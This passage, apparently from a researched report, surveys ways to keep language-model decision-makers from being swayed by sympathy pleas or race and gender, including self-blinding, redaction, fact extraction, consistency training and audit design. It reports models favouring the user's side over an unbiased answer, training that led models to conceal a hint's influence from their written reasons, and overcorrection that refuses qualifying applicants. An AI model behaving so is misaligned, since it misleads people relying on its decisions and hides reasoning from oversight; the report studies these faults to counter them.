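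The researchers measured how much race and gender changed the model's tendency to answer "yes", compared with the ninth, blind version. They used log odds, a scale on which an increase of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of approval to 79%.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full case | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
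| A request to decide as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full case followed by a redacted copy | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the decisions further from the blind ones, although the instructions narrowed some average gaps between groups. A model can treat groups more equally and still depart from its blind decisions, for instance by approving more people in every group. The redacted copy also failed by this measure, probably because the original text was still in the prompt.

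Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, the models used the tool in only 24% to 30% of cases, and 78% of Qwen's supposedly blind prompts still contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers redacted the prompts themselves and supplied the fresh copy's answer, both models usually adopted it. This brought their decisions closer to the blind decisions than any other method did, and no group had a significant advantage.

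A second experiment used 60 disputes, such as an argument between flatmates about washing up, and told the model which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 accepted the fresh copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly biased. The results show only that it sometimes rejected an unbiased answer that was available to it, but that is reason enough not to give the final decision to a copy that has read the plea.

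For sympathy appeals, an institution could make the fresh copy's decision final and use the other copy's decision only to flag cases for review. If a model refuses the mortgage applicant with a credit score of 672 without the hardship story but approves the loan with it, a person should review the file. The institution would need to run each version several times to rule out chance. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on hardship stories. Text that never reaches the deciding copy cannot influence it, so the likely weak point is whatever prepares the file.

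### Telling the model to ignore the plea

A warning is easy to add, but it can worsen decisions that were sound without it. *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tested a prompt meant to make models ignore misleading hints. On questions with no hint, the prompt cut the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model from 66% to 41%.

Models can also overcorrect, as some mock jurors seem to. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to favour the user, it began to favour the other side. A model warned against pity might likewise refuse people who qualify.

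Hwang and colleagues' warning to graders had mixed results. Chun and Elkins found that removing such instructions made little difference when the rule was numerical, so a warning may be least necessary for rules of that kind, where it is easiest to follow.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model writes an analysis of possible bias after the judge's first decision, and the judge then reconsiders, given that analysis and its earlier answer. This resembles reminding jurors at the end of a trial to disregard something. The method requires two more requests, and the judge still sees the material that may have swayed it.

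### Removing the plea without removing evidence

California already uses a model to hide information from decision-makers. A 2022 law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe bc2, the software they developed to remove these details, in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

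The software first converts each report to text. GPT-4.1 then finds the written account of the incident and, in a separate request, replaces the prohibited details with labels such as "Victim 3". A final check rejects any output in which too much of the remaining text has changed.

In a test on 1,067 real police narratives, 3.3% still contained something the law required the software to remove. The researchers also wanted it to remove locations. By that broader standard, an early version missed something in 30.0% of narratives and the corrected version in 6.7%. The second figure may be too low, because the researchers tested the corrected version on the same narratives in which they had found the errors.

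Redaction did not remove every clue to race. Given the full narratives for one White and one non-White arrestee from the same county, a statistical model correctly identified which was which 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 70% when the details covered by the law were removed, and to 63% when the other details that bc2 targets were removed as well. Deleting a hardship story could leave similar traces, such as a hospital's address or a gap in employment.

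Mentions of hardship are also harder to remove safely than mentions of race, because hardship is more often relevant to the decision. In their main test, Walia and colleagues counted what the software missed. A benefits agency would also need to count the relevant facts the software deleted, such as a hospital stay that excuses a late claim.

One untested remedy is to show applicants the edited file before the decision and let them object to deletions, much as parties to an AI arbitration can correct the summaries of their submissions. This would add delay, and applicants who understand the rules would make better use of it.

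### Extracting facts before the decision

An institution can list the information a decision needs instead of listing what to remove. In one design from *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model reads a document and answers one question about it in a fixed format. Ordinary software checks what it can, such as whether a supporting quotation appears in the document. Written rules then determine whether the answer is accepted and what the decision is.

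For the late claim, the question might be "On what date did the hospital admit the claimant?" The rule would receive a date and a quotation, so the account of a frightening night on the ward would not affect it. But if the question were "Did the claimant have good cause?", pity could influence the model's answer before the rule was applied, so the questions need to ask for dates and documents wherever possible. *Hybrid AI Patterns* advises against this design when nobody can write the decision as rules, so it suits a credit threshold better than a standard like "substantial progress".

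Extracting facts can also introduce errors. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of criminal court opinions, found that models occasionally invented text, particularly around special characters and uncommon legal terms. Checking quotations against the source would catch invented text, but not a real quotation that fails to support the extracted fact.

Rules about hardship often contain exceptions to exceptions. For example, a late claim might fail unless the claimant was ill, but illness might not excuse a claimant who could have applied online from bed. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with this structure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected seven applicants in 68 invented spacecraft certification cases. A prompt designed to fix the problem reduced the wrong rejections to four but introduced 20 wrong approvals.

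Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company developing an alternative in which a model helps write the rules as code and a conventional program applies them. The program made no errors on the company's own 225 cases, as expected, because its rules also defined the right answers. Better evidence comes from 949 cases in an independent legal benchmark, on which the program was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. Neither test included a sympathy appeal.

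A less rigid method lets the model decide but makes it check for missing evidence first. Afane and colleagues had a system extract the facts of an unemployment claim, list the legal requirements and compare the two. It could decide only if every requirement had enough evidence, and otherwise had to name what was missing. It reached 89% accuracy overall, including cases where the right response was to wait. Preparing the checklist takes legal expertise, and it could still leave out an unusual hardship that the law recognises.

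### Separate stages and checkable reasons

When hardship is relevant only to a discretionary decision, such as the sentence, an institution can separate that decision from the verdict, as American capital trials do with two hearings. In the forged-visa case, software would record the model's answer on forgery before sending a second request that mentioned the daughter and asked what sentence to impose, so the second answer could not change the first.

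This is an inference from court practice and self-blinding, since nobody appears to have tested it on models. It needs one extra request and someone to sort the facts in advance. Like separate hearings, it helps less when the same fact bears on both questions. Eloquent appeals could also still sway the second stage, so the institution would need to say which hardships count and how much.

At either stage, the institution can require a cited rule and a quoted fact for every conclusion. Software can confirm that both exist, and a reviewer can see whether the plea is the only support for an approval. But the stated reasons can omit the real cause of a decision. Self-blinding leaves a more useful record because the prompt sent to the fresh copy shows exactly what information that copy received.

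### Training for the same answer

Developers can also train a model to answer the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. This is called consistency training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) studies one version, in which the model first answers a question without the cue. The researchers then add a cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, and train the model to repeat its original response. This training reduced the influence of such cues on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

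Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that training a model to copy the whole response also made it less likely to mention the hint, even when the hint had changed its answer. A model judge with the same fault could respond to a sad story without any sign of it in its written reasons.

Imran and colleagues therefore rewarded only the rate at which a model gave the hinted answer:

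reward = −(rate with hint − rate without hint) × (F − rate with hint)

F is 1 if a response follows the hint and 0 if it does not. If a model gives the hinted answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it, a response that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.21 and one that does not gets +0.14. Training lowers the rate with the hint until the two rates match. This largely preserved the model's tendency to mention the hint. The method needed only 64 training questions, but 256 responses to each.

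The main danger in training a model to resist sympathy appeals is that it learns to ignore hardship even when hardship is relevant. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four forms of consistency training on two small models. Hints towards the right answer lost about as much influence as hints towards the wrong one. The methods also worked best when the hint came before the answer options, as it had during training. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. An applicant might defeat similar training by moving the plea to the last paragraph.

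Wang, Zhao and colleagues attached false claims of popular agreement equally often to right and wrong answers, so that models could not use the claims as a guide. They rewarded correct answers and penalised agreeing with a claimed majority that was wrong. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy with misleading claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, and the model still did well when the claimed majority was right. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also reports that training on biased examples made model judges more resistant without reducing their general accuracy.

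A model can solve a multiple-choice question without knowing what most people think, but it cannot apply a good-cause rule without knowing about the illness. Training a model to handle sympathy appeals would require presenting the same hardship stories under two rules, one that excludes hardship and one that counts it, and rewarding the correct decision under each. This proposal is untested, and it would require access to the model's training, which many institutions lack.

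### Several judges with the same weakness

Using several models can smooth out random mistakes but not a bias they all share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of the panel:

effective number of judges = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation]

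Ten judges are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including across models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge.

If every judge on a panel leans towards applicants who tell a sad story, the judges will agree more often, but partly because they share this bias. As with human juries, majority voting could even increase the bias in close cases.

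Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove for a simple model of scoring that the scores alone cannot show whether judges agree because of quality or because of a shared weakness. They therefore rewrite some texts to change only a feature such as formatting or length, and the same judges score both versions. The method then reduces the part of the scores that changed and generally gives less weight to judges that reacted strongly.

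This method reduced average error by 7.4% on scoring tasks and raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on the other tasks, compared with the best existing method on each of 12 datasets. The judges were all fairly small open models. An institution could use the same method with pleas and neutral texts, but Shin and Sala did not test that. Any rewrite that changed a relevant fact would teach the panel to ignore evidence.

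### What a human appeal can correct

An appeals process can restore a relevant hardship that an earlier step deleted. The applicant would receive the rule, the facts used and a list of what the system removed, and could then say what was missing. If a reviewer found the missing material relevant, they would add it in plain words and have the case decided again.

Human reviewers don't always catch a model's mistakes. Afane and colleagues cite research showing that some reviewers rely too heavily on a system's suggestions, while others dismiss good ones. The research they cite also shows that clear signals of uncertainty help people see when to intervene. A list of missing facts gives reviewers such a signal, but a confident refusal does not.

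An appeal is a better safeguard if the person can use it before the decision takes effect. Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, and many had lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered.

Allowing appeals to a reviewer also lets sympathy influence decisions again, because the reviewer may read the full story and respond to it as the judges in *Heart Versus Head* did. Only people with the time and confidence to appeal will benefit. The reviewer's decisions need testing too.

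### Designing an audit

Suppose a university uses a model to decide appeals about late work. A student must have made "substantial progress" by the deadline or provide a medical note dated within two days of it. To test whether emotional pleas change the decisions, the university starts by making several versions of each past appeal.

| Version | What the file contains | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
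| Neutral | The original facts and a neutral passage | Applies the rule |
| Neutral, run again | Exactly the same text | Changes only by chance |
| Plea | The original facts and an emotional account | Decides as in the neutral version |
| Evidence | A relevant fact changed, in plain words | Changes the decision if the rule requires it |
| Evidence and plea | The changed fact and the emotional account | Decides as in the evidence version |

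The neutral passage and the plea should be within 10% of each other in length, as in Chun and Elkins's study. Both should also preserve the facts and logic of the original text, a useful standard from *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026). A plea that mentions a doctor may imply a medical note, so staff who do not know the purpose of the audit could check whether the passages meet this standard. The plea should also appear in different places, because consistency training worked badly when Gupta and colleagues moved the hint.

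The evidence versions are positive controls, in which the decision should change. They would also show if a safeguard works by deleting everything about illness, because adding a valid medical note would then not change the decision.

The cases should include clear refusals, clear approvals and close ones. The university could find the close cases by asking two staff members to decide each appeal independently and selecting those on which they disagree. The audit should report the three groups separately and count changes in each direction, as Imran and colleagues did with answers that moved towards or away from a hint. In this invented example, each group has 430 pairs.

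| Type of case | Refusal became approval | Approval became refusal | Drift in points | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusals | 2 | 1 | +0.2 | 0.7% |
| Clear approvals | 0 | 9 | −2.1 | 2.1% |
| Close cases | 17 | 4 | +3.0 | 4.9% |
| All cases | 19 | 14 | +0.4 | 2.6% |

The plea helped students in close cases and hurt some who already qualified, perhaps because it made their work sound weaker. These effects are not apparent from the overall shift, which looks harmless. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 17 to 4, or 9 to 0, less than 1% of the time.

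If a model gives whole-number marks instead of decisions, the marks can hide small changes. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used the probability of each possible mark to calculate an average mark. Suppose that with the neutral text, a model gives a 70% probability to a mark of 3 and 30% to a mark of 4, and that with the plea, these become 60% and 40%. The most likely mark is 3 both times, but the average rises from 3.3 to 3.4. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

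### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the approval rate in close cases is 50% with neutral text and 53% with a plea. If the university used different students' appeals in the two groups, it would need about 4,350 cases in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most of those cases are needed to offset the ordinary differences between students' appeals.

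Using both versions of the same appeal removes those differences, so only the pairs in which the decision changes matter. If 5% of pairs change and the drift is three points, 4% must move towards approval and 1% away from it. The number of pairs needed is then:

pairs = [1.96 × √0.05 + 0.84 × √(0.05 − 0.03²)]² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 430

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. A more erratic model needs a larger audit. If 20% of pairs changed, detecting the same three-point drift would take about 1,740 pairs.

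Failing to detect a drift does not prove that it is small. The university would need about 480 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the drift is within three points of zero, assuming the true drift is zero and 5% of pairs change. It should also set that three-point limit before seeing the results, based on how many wrong decisions it would accept.

Running ten appeals 43 times each also produces 430 pairs, but they contain far less information about other appeals. Suppose a plea raises approvals by 30 points in one of every ten appeals and has no effect on the rest, for an average of three points. A random sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing no susceptible appeal, and in that case more runs would not reveal the problem. A sample of 430 different appeals would contain about 43 susceptible ones.

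The formula for a panel of judges also applies here. If the correlation between runs of the same appeal is 0.5, 43 runs of each of ten appeals provide about as much information as 20 independent pairs. Repeated runs still help measure how much a model's decisions vary on a particular file and confirm that a change in one student's decision was not due to chance. But once the university has a few runs of each appeal, it will learn more about pleas in general by adding new appeals.

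The university can test a safeguard by running the same appeals with and without it. A successful safeguard would reduce the drift caused by pleas without making the model miss more valid medical notes. If staff adjust the safeguard after seeing the results, they need new appeals and pleas for the final test.

The university also has to repeat the audit, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, although the prompt stayed the same and the provider announced no new version.
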